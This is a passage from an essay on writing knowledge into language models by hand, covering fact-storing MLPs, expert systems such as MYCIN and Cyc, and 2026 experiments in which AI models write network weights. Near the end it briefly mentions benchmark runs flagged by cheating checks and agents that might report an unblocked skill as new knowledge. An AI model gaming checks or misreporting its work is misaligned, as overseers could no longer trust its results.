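Useless text also takes up space in a model. When seven-eighths of the training text was junk, Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored 20 times less about useful facts that appeared 100 times in training. Adding a special marker to the useful text reduced the loss to a factor of two. A writer who recorded only useful facts would avoid this waste, so matching the facts in a billion-weight model trained on the web may take well under 200 million lines.

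### The long tail

The first part of the writing would bring the largest gains, because a few words account for most of any text. By a regularity called Zipf's law, the second most common word appears about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. In an idealised language with a million words that followed this rule exactly, coverage would grow like this:

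| Most common words covered | Share of running text |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52% |
| 10,000 | 68% |
| 100,000 | 84% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% |

Each additional 16 percentage points of coverage takes ten times as many entries. Covering every word in a sentence takes even more. If words occurred independently, a component that covered 84% of them would have every word in only about 3% of 20-word sentences (0.84²⁰). To have every word in 90% of such sentences, it would need about 930,000 of the million entries.

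The idealised example exaggerates the problem for vocabulary, since readers can often guess what an unfamiliar word means and can manage knowing about 40,000 words, but facts and combinations of words have no such natural limit.

Li tested 93 open models, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, on 1,400 questions about facts at seven levels of obscurity. Each tenfold increase in size raised the share of correct answers by roughly the same number of percentage points. Even the largest model could not reliably state the field of a computer scientist with only 10 to 50 citations and give one correct detail of their work.

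So the long tail of rare facts is a problem for training as well as for writing. Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity fell from 2 bits per weight to 1 when each fact appeared 100 times in training instead of 1,000. Writing has the advantage in this respect, because an entry can be written from a single mention of a fact, however rare it is.

The writer still has to know the fact. When Li used GPT-5 to write the questions, about 82% fell into the two easiest levels, whatever difficulty the prompt requested. An AI agent writing from memory would probably have the same limitation. For harder questions, Li used publication records and Wikidata, a public database of facts. An agent could also copy entries from a database, but people have already written those down. Li cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion weights to memorise all of Wikidata, which suggests that it is better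 to leave such facts in the database and look them up.

### Storing a fact without training

Facts seem harder to compress than skills, even within one trained model. Li cites a trend in which performance per weight on reasoning and following instructions doubles about every three and a half months. But among 100 models with known release dates, the number of obscure facts recalled by models of the same size did not measurably increase with newer releases. A skill can take up less space when a better method is found, but a fact such as the year a particular contest began has to be stored because no method can work it out.

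Storing a word is also different from knowing what it means. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) describes heavily compressed small language models that can still write rare words but can no longer define them. A written vocabulary could have the same weakness if it listed words without enough information to use them.

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, showed how to store facts in an MLP without gradient descent. They treat a fact as a key, such as "capital of France", paired with a value, such as "Paris". The MLP receives the key as a list of numbers, called its embedding, and must return a list that matches the right value's embedding better than any other value's.

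In the simplest version of their construction, each input slot has its own neuron. Suppose the four slots are France, Japan, capital and currency. The key for "capital of France" has 1 in the France slot, −1 in the capital slot and 0 in the others. Each neuron multiplies the relu of its own slot by a weighted sum of all the slots. The relu is 1 for the France neuron and 0 for the others, so only the France neuron is active. If it gives the capital slot a weight of −7 and its own slot a weight of 0, the sum is −7 × −1 = 7. The output is 1 × 7 = 7, which could be the code for Paris. To change the answer, the builder changes the −7.

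Real embeddings aren't divided into such neat slots, so Dugan and colleagues choose the weights inside relu at random and solve linear equations to find the rest. Each number in the code requires one equation per fact. A final layer then expands the code into a full-length embedding. The code can be short because its length needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of possible answers.

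Compiling facts in this way took about 20 times as many weights as storing the same facts in an MLP trained by gradient descent. *MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reduced the gap to between 6 and 10 times with an improved construction, and to at most 3 times when the MLP was part of a small transformer. A gap of that size is tolerable, so inefficiency is not a strong reason to reject written facts.

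Making the facts usable is harder than storing them. In a transformer, attention has to find the key in a longer text and passes the MLP only an approximate version of it. If "Paris" scores 0.51 and "Lyon" 0.50, the MLP has stored the right answer, but a slight error in the key could reverse the order. With scores of 0.9 and 0.2, "Paris" would still come first. Garcia and colleagues found that a transformer could use the facts reliably only when the smallest gap between a right answer's score and a wrong one's was well above zero. Dugan and colleagues found that packing more facts into an MLP tended to make them harder for the transformer to retrieve.

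### Can the facts be written and the skill learned?

Dugan and colleagues tested this on an artificial task. They froze a constructed MLP inside a one-layer transformer and trained the rest to find one key in a string of meaningless symbols and give its value. Then they replaced the MLP with one that contained different facts. The transformer gave the new answers with more than 99% accuracy without further training, so it had learned to look up facts without memorising them.

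Garcia and colleagues ran an experiment closer to language, using sentences about books and their authors. They changed up to 10% of the facts by swapping in a new constructed MLP. The new MLP scored above 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that combines getting the changed facts right, keeping the others and handling rephrased prompts.

These results show that the two can be separated, but only on a very small scale. The transformers had one layer, and Dugan and colleagues had to simplify the architecture to make the facts usable. The construction also needs the embeddings of every key and value as input. In a pretrained language model, those embeddings would come from training. Someone could write the link from France to Paris, but the model's representations of France and Paris would still be learned.

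A much larger experiment also separates facts from skill, though its facts are not written by hand. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds a lookup table called Engram to a language model. An ordinary transformer can take six layers to recognise "Diana, Princess of Wales". Its early layers represent only Wales, later ones a royal title, and the sixth the person. Engram shortens this process by using a fixed formula to turn the last two or three tokens into row numbers, then adding those rows to the model's residual stream.

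Many phrases have more than one meaning, and unrelated phrases can share a row. The model therefore compares the retrieved numbers with the context and multiplies them by a gate between 0 and 1. When they don't fit the context, the gate is close to 0.

Cheng and colleagues compared two models of 26.7 billion weights, one of which had 5.7 billion of them in the table. The model with the table scored 60.4% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 57.4% for the other model, and 55.9% compared with 50.9% on BIG-Bench Hard. They then switched off the table in the finished model and compared its scores before and after.

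| Type of test | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | 29% to 44% |
| Reading comprehension | 81% to 93% |

Removing a part that a model has learned to rely on can cause other damage, so the scores measure only roughly what the table contained. But the difference between them is large. Most of the factual knowledge depended on the table, while the ability to read a passage and answer questions about it mostly depended on other parts of the model.

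A bigger table can add knowledge without slowing the model much. Prediction improved steadily as Cheng and colleagues enlarged the table from about 258,000 slots to 10 million. In a separate test, a table of 100 billion weights kept in ordinary computer memory slowed the model by at most 2.8%. But the table could not replace computation. With total size fixed, the model did best when the table had about 20% to 25% of the weights that are idle for any given token, and it did worse when the table had most of them.

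Gradient descent set every entry in Engram's table. A row is a list of numbers that is meaningful only in combination with the learned weights that process it, so a person could not write the row for "the Milky Way" by hand. A construction like the one Dugan and colleagues used might be able to calculate such rows from a list of facts and the host model's embeddings, but theirs has so far worked only in one-layer transformers.

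A simpler way to combine written facts with a learned skill is to let a trained model search documents. Li cites evidence that this works for rare facts that models fail to recall from their weights. Anyone can read and correct the documents, but the model needs to understand English before it can use them.

That understanding is much harder to move into a table. "Capital of France" has the same answer in nearly every sentence, but the meaning of "bank" depends on the words around it. In Engram, the learned gate and the rest of the network handle this dependence on context. Encyclopaedic facts are the easiest knowledge to write separately, but Mollica and Piantadosi did not count them. Nearly all of their estimate is word meanings, and nobody has yet worked out what the entries for those should contain.

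## What happened when people wrote the knowledge down

People wrote knowledge into computers long before anyone could compile a program into a transformer. Most of them built expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from specialists.

Hand-written knowledge did well at first, although Sutton reads this history as a series of defeats for it. In the 1960s and 1970s, the AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell tried to build general-purpose problem solvers. According to AI100's *Does it appear "building in how we think" works*, an essay from a long-running Stanford study of the field, expert systems built on hand-written knowledge easily surpassed these in the 1980s.

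### Medical advice from a few hundred rules

Stanford researchers developed MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. They wrote its knowledge as several hundred if-then rules. One of them, slightly simplified, was that if a bacterium is rod-shaped, gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain) and grows without oxygen, there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it is a *Bacteroides*. When two rules of strength x and y supported the same conclusion, MYCIN combined them with the formula

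x + y × (1 − x)

A second rule of strength 0.4 would raise the total from 0.6 to 0.76 (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4).

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN with doctors on ten difficult cases of meningitis. A physician who didn't know how MYCIN worked chose the cases. Five infectious disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. Eight meningitis experts from other institutions then rated all the prescriptions, including the treatment each patient had received, without knowing that one of the prescribers was a program.

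| Prescriber | Ratings of "acceptable", out of 80 | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty specialist | 50 (62.5%) | 1 |
| Treatment the patients received | 46 (57.5%) | 0 |
| Lowest-rated faculty specialist | 34 (42.5%) | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 3 |

MYCIN's lead of two ratings out of 80 is too small to show that it was better than the best specialist, but the test is good evidence that it was about as good as the specialists. Choosing a drug before the laboratory has identified the organism takes judgement, and the experts often disagreed with one another, so the result counts against the view that written rules work only for well-defined algorithms.

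MYCIN relied on doctors for perception and reading, though. They examined the patient, read the chart, and reduced the illness to a list of findings, such as a purple rash or a headache that had lasted a week. MYCIN then applied its rules to that list.

### Configuring computers at DEC

The best-known industrial system had a tidier task, checking orders for VAX computers at Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). A VAX typically had about 90 components, and customers often ordered parts that didn't work together or left out parts they needed. Technical editors checked every order, which delayed production, and DEC had failed several times to automate the work.

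John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University wrote a rule-based program called R1 to do it, and DEC renamed it XCON. As McDermott explains in *The Formative Years*, the program takes an order, works out what to add or replace, and draws diagrams of where everything goes. DEC used it regularly from January 1980.

Stephen Polit of DEC writes in *R1 And Beyond* that the first version of R1, also called XCON, had about 750 rules. It grew to about 1,000 rules by the time DEC's own staff could maintain it, and to 2,500 by the mid-1980s. According to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with an accuracy of 95% to 98%, and it saved DEC an estimated $25 million a year.

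DEC also used written rules to design hardware. Expert designers wrote rules for a program called SID, which expanded them into a much larger set of design routines. According to LIMSWiki's *Expert system*, SID generated 93% of the logic gates in the VAX 9000's processor, and its results were often better than the experts' own.

These programs dealt with things that people had made. DEC's engineers had designed the boards and cabinets, so someone at the company could find out exactly which board fitted where. XCON needed a lot of knowledge, including many special cases, but a specification for it existed, even if no one had yet collected it in one place.

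Systems of this size were also unusual. According to *AI memories*, an industry recollection published by Software Memories, a good commercial tool could handle hundreds of rules, and only a few expert systems had thousands.

### Cyc

Douglas Lenat started a far more ambitious project in 1984. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) argued that expert systems broke down on problems their builders hadn't foreseen and took too much labour to write. They thought a large store of general knowledge would help with both. A program given a problem outside its specialty could fall back on common sense, and new knowledge would be easier to add when the system already contained something similar.

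A system needs some common sense before it can fill such a store by reading. For example, "they" means the police in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", but it means the demonstrators if "feared" is replaced with "advocated". *CYC* (Lenat, 1995) therefore describes a plan for people to write roughly a million basic facts by hand, which the system would use from the mid-1990s to learn more by reading. Lenat recalled thinking at the start that the plan had little chance of success, but that there was no alternative.

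The facts were ones that writers leave out because every reader knows them. For example, you have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter, but half a table isn't a table.

To find such facts, Cyc's staff looked for places in ordinary text where the writer had left something unstated and expected the reader to know it. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet". If "roof" replaces "head", "its" refers to the barn instead of the horse. A staff member who noticed this would record that horses have heads and barns have roofs, then look for the most general version that was still normally true, such as "animals have heads". Other facts to add would be that a horse has only one head, keeps the same one for life, and shares it with no other horse.

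General rules greatly reduced how much Cyc's staff had to write. Recording that a moose is not a mouse, and doing the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living things, would take on the order of 100 million entries. The staff instead used the standard classification of living things and added one rule: two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other. So people can find short statements of at least some common sense.

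The system reasons by chaining such rules together. Suppose someone tells Cyc that a person is watching their daughter take her first step, and asks whether the person is smiling. The rules it needs include these:

- A person's daughter is one of their children.
- People love their children.
- Taking a first step is a significant accomplishment.
- When someone you love accomplishes something significant, you are happy.
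- When something makes you happy, you smile.

Together they give the answer "yes", and the chain of rules also explains why. Each rule is true only by default, so the result is an argument, not a proof.

By 1995, the Cyc project had taken 100 person-years of work and produced about a million hand-written assertions. In 2023, Lenat and Marcus put the totals at 2,000 person-years and tens of millions of assertions. Yuxi Liu's *Cyc*, a critical history of the project, gives the cost as $200 million.

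### What Cyc could do in the end

Cyc could instantly answer questions that nobody had written an answer to, such as how many thumbs Abraham Lincoln's great-grandmother had. It was also useful in a medical project with the Cleveland Clinic, where researchers had statistical links between genetic mutations and diseases, many of them coincidental. Cyc searched for a chain of causes that could explain each link. One chain ran from a mutation through a protein and a chemical reaction to early bone loss. If that chain was correct, the patient would also have slightly raised vitamin D, which researchers could check in the records.

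MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes another application at the same hospital. It found patients for clinical studies from requests typed in English. The application required new medical knowledge and a new interface, so the system had not been ready for hospital use even with 30 years' worth of common-sense knowledge.

Speed was a persistent problem for Cyc. In principle, a single general procedure could draw every conclusion from its rules, but it was far too slow, so Cyc's staff wrote special-purpose reasoners, 20 of them by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. One stores chains of locations in advance, so that finding out whether Austin is in the Milky Way takes a single lookup. Lenat admitted that the general procedure had run out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and that the team had quietly switched it off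 about ten years earlier without anyone missing it.

Cyc never became able to learn mainly by reading. In a 1995 article, Lenat expressed high hopes for the next ten years. In 2023, he and Marcus were still proposing ways to translate English sentences into Cyc's formal language, now with the help of language models. They conceded that Cyc often lacked broad or deep enough knowledge, was often too slow, and handled language less well than ChatGPT.

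Opinions differ about what this means. Liu concludes that there is no evidence Cyc ever had general intelligence. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls Cyc a "magnificent experiment", though he never managed to use it. Ramanathan Guha, who worked on Cyc in its early years, says in Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* that Cyc's techniques for representing context and organising hierarchies have affected most people's lives.

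Cyc clearly failed to meet its own main goal. The quality of its common sense is harder to judge because the company kept most of Cyc private. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) suggests this secrecy as a possible reason for Cyc's lukewarm reception elsewhere.

### A written grammar of English

Grammar is a smaller body of knowledge than common sense, and linguists have come much closer to writing it down. Dan Flickinger and colleagues at Stanford have worked on the English Resource Grammar since the early 1990s. It consists of precise rules and a dictionary that a program can use to work out a sentence's structure and much of its literal meaning.

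In 2004, Baldwin, Bender and colleagues tested the English Resource Grammar on sentences from the British National Corpus, a large collection of ordinary English. The grammar's dictionary contained every word in only 32% of the sentences. The grammar found at least one analysis for 57% of those, and a correct one for 83% of the sentences it analysed. It therefore correctly analysed about 15% of the whole sample (0.32 × 0.57 × 0.83).

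The test allowed no guessing at unknown words, so it understates what the grammar could do. Most of the other failures came from constructions missing from the grammar and uses of known words missing from the dictionary. Linguists added both, and later versions found an analysis for well over four-fifths of the sentences in newspapers and encyclopaedias. This is strong evidence that linguists can cover most of English syntax by patiently writing rules.

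Most sentences have several possible analyses, so a system must also choose the right one. In "I saw the man with the telescope", either person could have the telescope, and a long sentence can have thousands of grammatical readings that no human reader would notice. Each rule added to cover a rare construction also creates new, wrong readings of common sentences.

The grammar's developers deal with this by training a statistical model to rank the readings, using sentences where people have marked the right one. In 2005, Toutanova and colleagues reported that their best such model picked exactly the right analysis for about 76% of sentences. The linguists wrote down which readings are possible, but the model learned from data which ones are likely.

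### Speech and translation at IBM

Speech recognition depends almost entirely on what is likely. In the 1970s, many researchers tried to build in knowledge of phonetics and grammar. A group at IBM under Frederick Jelinek chose the words that maximised this product instead:

P(words) × P(sound | words)

The first factor is how probable the words are in English, which the group estimated by counting word sequences in text. The second is how probable the recorded sound would be if someone had said those words, which they estimated from recordings.

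"Recognise speech" and "wreck a nice beach" sound alike. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sound fits the second phrase slightly better, with a probability of 0.3 against 0.2. If the first phrase is 100 times more common in text, it is still about 67 times more likely overall (100 × 0.2 / 0.3). This comparison needs no hand-written rule about either phrase. AI100 describes how statistics steadily replaced linguistics in speech recognition from then on.

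IBM researchers then applied the same formula to translation. To translate from French, their program looked for the English sentence that maximised P(English) × P(French | English), using probabilities estimated from the bilingual records of the Canadian parliament. In *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation* (1990), Brown and colleagues reported that their system had learned to pair the English "hear" with the French "bravo", with a probability of 0.99, rather than with *entendre*, as a person writing a dictionary would have done. Members of parliament mostly use "hear" when they shout "Hear, hear!", which appears in the French record as "Bravo!"

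In this example, the data supplied something a dictionary writer would miss, but the learned system was wrong almost everywhere outside its own domain.

In a US government evaluation in 1993, IBM's statistical system, Candide, scored 0.58 for fluency, against 0.54 for Systran, a commercial system built on hand-written rules. Systran led by 0.74 to 0.67 on adequacy, a measure of how much of the meaning was preserved. Hand-written translation rules had been good enough to sell for decades, but statistical systems later overtook them because only the statistical systems could use the growing supply of translated text to improve. By 2007, Google had replaced Systran with a statistical system of its own.

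### How the written systems ran into trouble

Expert system builders called their main problem the knowledge acquisition bottleneck, the difficulty of turning what experts know into explicit rules. Cyc gives a rough measure of it. Its million assertions took 100 person-years, which is 10,000 per person per year, or about one every ten minutes of working time. This is the slower of the two writing speeds assumed in the previous section. The total includes time spent on software and on changes to the formal language, so the writing itself went somewhat faster.

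When the company tried larger teams, total output generally fell, because the work became less coherent and managers had more layers to deal with. For example, if two writers represent "owning a house" differently, their rules don't combine.

A brittle system fails at the edge of the domain it was planned for. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, gave the standard example in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984). If someone told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, it would recommend two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. That would probably kill the bacteria, but the patient would die of diarrhoea long before then. MYCIN's rules covered killing organisms, but not keeping a patient alive in the meantime or recognising a case outside their scope.

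Cyc's broad knowledge was supposed to prevent such mistakes, but it also had gaps. In its early years, Cyc inferred that a bronze statue melted into slag was still a statue. The staff had recorded that bronze stays bronze when it melts, but had not thought to record that a statue has to keep more or less its original shape.

Rules can also interfere with one another. In 1995, Lenat described a trap that builders of expert systems knew well. When two rules conflicted, a writer would slightly adjust the numerical strength of one, say from 0.9998 to 0.99982, so that the right rule won. But that change could also make the rule override an unrelated third rule. Lenat considered this unmanageable with dozens of people making up numbers for hundreds of thousands of rules.

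Cyc handled contradictions by dividing its knowledge into contexts, each with its own assumptions. For example, the rule that you can see people's noses holds in a context with enough light, and a different rule applies in the dark. A software tool also warned writers when a new assertion contradicted an old one. These measures kept contradictions under control, but writers had to make another decision for every entry.

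Even rules that are right when first written need upkeep. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system. XCON needed constant changes as DEC introduced new options, and eventually some expensive rewriting. DEC's first maintenance team consisted mostly of engineers with no expertise in AI and no experience with XCON's programming language, and they needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon to take over. DEC later trained maintainers with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship.

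Medical knowledge changes too. *Specialized Explanations for Dosage Selection* (1980) gives the example of two similar antibiotics, nafcillin and methicillin. Doctors came to prefer nafcillin for certain infections after reports that methicillin could inflame the kidneys, so someone had to update MYCIN. Written rules have an advantage because a person can change one directly. In one test case, MYCIN had an up-to-date drug combination that doctors could otherwise find only in recent issues of specialist journals.

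The last difficulty is graded judgement, which Cyc's designers handled least satisfactorily. They gave up numerical strengths except where statistics existed. Instead, Cyc collects the arguments for and against each answer and applies rules to choose between them, such as preferring the more specific argument. Lenat and Marcus illustrate this with Fred, a Spaniard who lives in Vitoria. If most Spaniards speak Spanish at home but most people in Vitoria speak Basque, Cyc concludes that Fred speaks Basque.

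This works when one argument is clearly more specific than the other. It helps little when three weak clues in a sentence suggest that "bank" means a riverbank and two stronger ones suggest money. The writer also has to be right about what is usual. Most people in Vitoria speak Spanish at home, so the general rule would have given a better answer than the specific one that overrides it.

Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT, made a similar criticism in Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* (2025). She pointed out that not all people love their children, and that seeing something you love doesn't always make you smile. She thinks symbolic rules are powerful where they help, but she called turning common sense into mathematics "almost surely a bad idea".

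### How much of this still applies

The commercial failures are weak evidence about what rules can do. After MYCIN's good result, Yu and colleagues still listed its cost, legal implications and acceptability to doctors as open questions, none of which concern the quality of its rules. At DEC, competing groups couldn't hire enough trained people, and the company's project funding favoured quick results.

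Cyc also had money troubles. According to MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp*, the project became an independent company in 1994, when it was still years or decades away from a commercial product, and got its first substantial government contract in 1996. But it survived for decades after that, longer than almost any other AI project, so lack of time doesn't convincingly explain why it failed to learn by reading.

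MYCIN and XCON succeeded partly because people or other software prepared their input, and trained networks can now do some of that work. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher who worked with Kaelbling, built a system in which a trained network recognises objects in a picture and a written procedure answers questions such as whether the rubber object is behind the green one. According to Mao, a network alone would need 700,000 examples to reach 99% accuracy, while the combined system needs a tenth as many and reaches 92% with a hundredth as many. This removes an obstacle that kept expert systems narrow, but the perception is still trained, so it supports hybrid systems rather than fully written ones.

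The cost of writing knowledge down has changed the most. Liu's figures for Cyc, $200 million for 30 million rules, work out to almost $7 per rule. The AI model in Ok and Lee's experiment wrote facts for about 0.7 cents each, roughly a thousand times less. The comparison favours the AI because a fact is easier to write than a well-generalised rule about horses' heads, but even a tenfold correction would leave the AI roughly a hundred times cheaper. Coding agents could also take over much of the maintenance that DEC found expensive.

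AI systems that write knowledge down still have to be accurate and consistent. Lenat and Marcus asked GPT-3, an early language model, to translate into Cyc's language a question about whether someone had touched a blue object in the capital of France on a certain date. The translation looked almost right at first, but it had the date touching the object. GPT-3 is now too old for its mistakes to be strong evidence about current models. A more serious concern is that Cyc's larger teams lost coherence, since a thousand AI agents writing in parallel would also have to agree on how to represent things.

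None of these projects put its rules into a neural network, but doing so could have solved only some of their problems. A network applies all its weights in one pass, so it could avoid some of the searching that made Cyc slow, though long arguments would still need many layers or many passes because each step depends on the one before. A host model could also read ordinary English, which Cyc never did well. But compiling the rule about bronze into weights would not have added the missing rule about statues. The bottleneck, the gaps and the wrong guesses about what is usual all concern the content of the rules, so they would be the same in any format.

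The English Resource Grammar is the hardest case to dismiss. Its writers were experts who worked on it for decades, left it open to outsiders, and succeeded with the parts of English that have definite rules. They still needed a trained model to choose between possible readings of a sentence. More linguists would have added more constructions, but they would not have known how often each reading occurs. No earlier writer could supply those frequencies from memory, but an AI model trained on a great deal of English might be able to write down some of them along with the rules.

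## What happens when an AI writes the language knowledge

Large language models have learned from far more English than the people who wrote Cyc and the English Resource Grammar could ever read, and the best models can now do weight-space programming, which means setting another network's weights directly. In November 2026, several groups tested this ability. The components the models wrote for exact procedures were almost flawless. Their language components worked, but most performed far worse than small models pretrained on text.

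### Reading, repairing and writing small networks

Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) coined the term in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as rows of numbers, and asked it to work out what a network did, repair a faulty one, or write a new one. Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, pointed out that some of the eight experiments rested on thousands of trials and others on three or four right answers. But Takehi's team released complete logs, and other researchers soon repeated the work.

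Reading was the shallowest of these skills. Astra correctly named the game that each of four networks played. Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, got the same result, and Astra's accuracy fell to chance when they shuffled the weights, so it was using them. But most of the information was in the first layer, and a person can also use a simple heatmap of that layer to see where things appear on the board. On three new games the researchers designed, Astra recovered the layout but mostly missed how the games worked.

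In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. When Kundu asked which language each of three small text models had learned, Claude answered "English" all 15 times, although one had learned Python and another Japanese in Roman letters. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) describes this kind of reading as "local arithmetic plus priors".

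Repairing networks worked better. One network drove a simulated car that always stalled at a ramp. Astra changed 3.5% of the network's weights in a single reply, and the car then succeeded in all 1,024 test runs.

The most impressive results came from writing networks. Astra wrote one that scored 517 at a miniature version of Breakout, while a network of the same shape scored 25 after 500 million steps of training with PPO. That baseline was probably weak, since other researchers have reported scores of about 679 with training, though perhaps under different conditions. But Astra's result was not luck. Goworek and colleagues got scores of 514, 550 and 307 from three new networks, and an average of 515 on a version of the game with left and right swapped, which Astra could not have seen.

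Astra's original network used only 815 of its 20,486 weights. Its first layer calculated where the ball would land relative to the paddle, and its second layer moved the paddle there. Two AI agents independently translated the weights back into Python without running the network, and both programs produced the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that Goworek and colleagues tested. Astra had therefore designed a program and compiled it into the network's weights. Earlier models could already design a program, but their networks played much worse. Claude Opus 5 wrote a Breakout program that scored 580, while its networks scored only about 31.

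Kundu found much the same with Claude. The control networks it repaired or wrote all implemented textbook controllers. *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* describes written weights that steer a real tractor, another task with a known method.

Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026), in *WeightBench*, built a benchmark of 42 tasks, each scored from 0 to 1.

| Kind of task | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
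|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Repairing networks | 0.404 | 0.571 |
| Writing networks from nothing | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Recognising impossible edits | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Compressing networks without data | 0.207 | 0.220 |

The scores are lower bounds, because a run that triggered the automatic cheating checks counted as zero until someone reviewed it, and GPT-6.1 Sol skipped four of the repair tasks. The high scores for writing fit the other results, since the writing tasks involve game players and logic circuits, and none of them requires knowledge of language.

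### A higher maths score without new mathematics

The result that attracted the most attention did involve a language model. Takehi and colleagues asked Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics. Astra edited 131,072 of the model's 0.8 billion weights, and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems, rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

Astra's edit reduced repetition in Qwen's answers rather than adding mathematical knowledge, so it is not strong evidence that an AI can hand-specify a knowledge-heavy capability. Before the edit, Qwen got stuck repeating itself, and 93.0% of its answers ran into the length limit. An unfinished answer scores nothing, even if it starts well. Astra traced the loops to one pattern of numbers that two layers were adding to the residual stream, and removed it. Afterwards, only 33.1% of answers hit the limit. As Goedecke (2026) wrote in *LLMs are not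 superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, the model had not been bad at mathematics in the first place.

Kundu's replication supports this, because Claude got an even larger gain by changing different weights. It raised the score from 6.7% to as much as 58.1% by editing weights at the output, where the model scores each possible next token. Claude changed the token scores for "Wait" and for the marker that ends the model's reasoning, and rescaled all the token scores so that the model chose its next token more randomly.

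For example, suppose the token that continues a loop has a score of 6 and the best alternative has a score of 2. Probabilities depend exponentially on scores, so the model leaves the loop about one time in 56. Halving the scores to 3 and 1 raises that to about one time in eight. Rescaling alone took Qwen to between 20.9% and 22.1%, though it adds no mathematical knowledge. None of Claude's edits helped Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops.

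Ok and Lee also tested the model that Astra had edited on multiple-choice questions, where it did not have to write out any reasoning. It scored 49.6% on one maths benchmark, compared with 49.2% for the original. The gain disappeared because there were no long answers in which the model could get stuck in loops.

AI writers also tried to add knowledge to pretrained models, in 87 runs across 15 models, so that the models would answer more school science questions correctly. In 30 runs the writer made small edits that moved the representations of science words towards written definitions, or added neurons for written facts. These attempts did little. Models that already scored above 75% stayed within about a point of their starting score. Models that started near chance gained up to about 12 points, but often because the writer had overwritten them with its own rules.

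*Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) describes a more successful kind of edit. An AI editor received 16 worked examples of a language task and changed a model's weights so that the model could do the task without examples in its prompt. This worked about as well as ordinary fine-tuning on six tasks, but not when the wording of the prompt changed. Here too, the edit mostly made permanent an ability the model already had when given examples.

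In their benchmark, Marasini and colleagues count an edit as impossible if it requires knowledge the model never learned. They test whether agents can tell missing knowledge from a blocked skill, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored no better than chance. An agent that can't tell the difference may unblock an existing skill and report it as new knowledge.

### Thirteen exact tasks and four language tasks

A fairer test of writing weights starts with an empty transformer, so that no trained weights can supply the knowledge. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 such a transformer and forbade any training. Claude wrote weights, saw the model's accuracy on 200 examples, and revised them, usually 30 to 50 times. The researchers then scored the resulting model on new examples.

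On 13 algorithmic tasks, such as multiplying five-digit numbers or finding a greatest common divisor, both runs of every task scored 100%. Results were worse on four language tasks.

| Task | What the model must decide | Result on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Question type | Whether a question asks for a person, place, number, description, abbreviation or other thing | 87.3% |
| Sentiment | Whether a film-review sentence is positive or negative | Well above always giving the most common answer |
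| Inference | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or neither | Well above always giving the most common answer |
| Paraphrase | Whether two sentences mean the same | Below always giving the most common answer |

The question-type model is a list of about 400 keyword patterns in order of priority. An attention head picks the pattern with the highest value of

300 × priority − 3 × position

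Questions have at most 80 characters, so the penalty for position never exceeds 240. A pattern one step higher in priority therefore always wins, and position only breaks ties. "Who" at the start of a question outranks nouns for places, so "Who found the source of the river?" correctly counts as asking for a person. But a long question that starts with "What is the" needs a noun from the list. If nobody had thought to include "volcano", "What is the tallest volcano in Ecuador?" would count as a request for a description.

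For sentiment, Claude wrote 1,515 word patterns and one rule about negation. The first layer finds the patterns. The next layer checks for an earlier word such as "not" and flips any positive evidence that follows it, and the last layer adds up the evidence. "Not a good film" correctly comes out negative. But the rule would also flip both compliments in "not only funny but moving", unless one of the patterns covered the phrase. Claude's model is a much larger version of the amateur project's word list for judging film reviews.

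Detecting paraphrases is hard for such methods because no single word is evidence for either answer. "Shares rose 4% on Monday" and "Shares fell 4% on Monday" differ by one word but have opposite meanings, while "The stock gained 4% at the start of the week" means the same as the first sentence but has few words in common with it. A model has to compare the sentences' meanings, and Claude had no compact rule for doing that.

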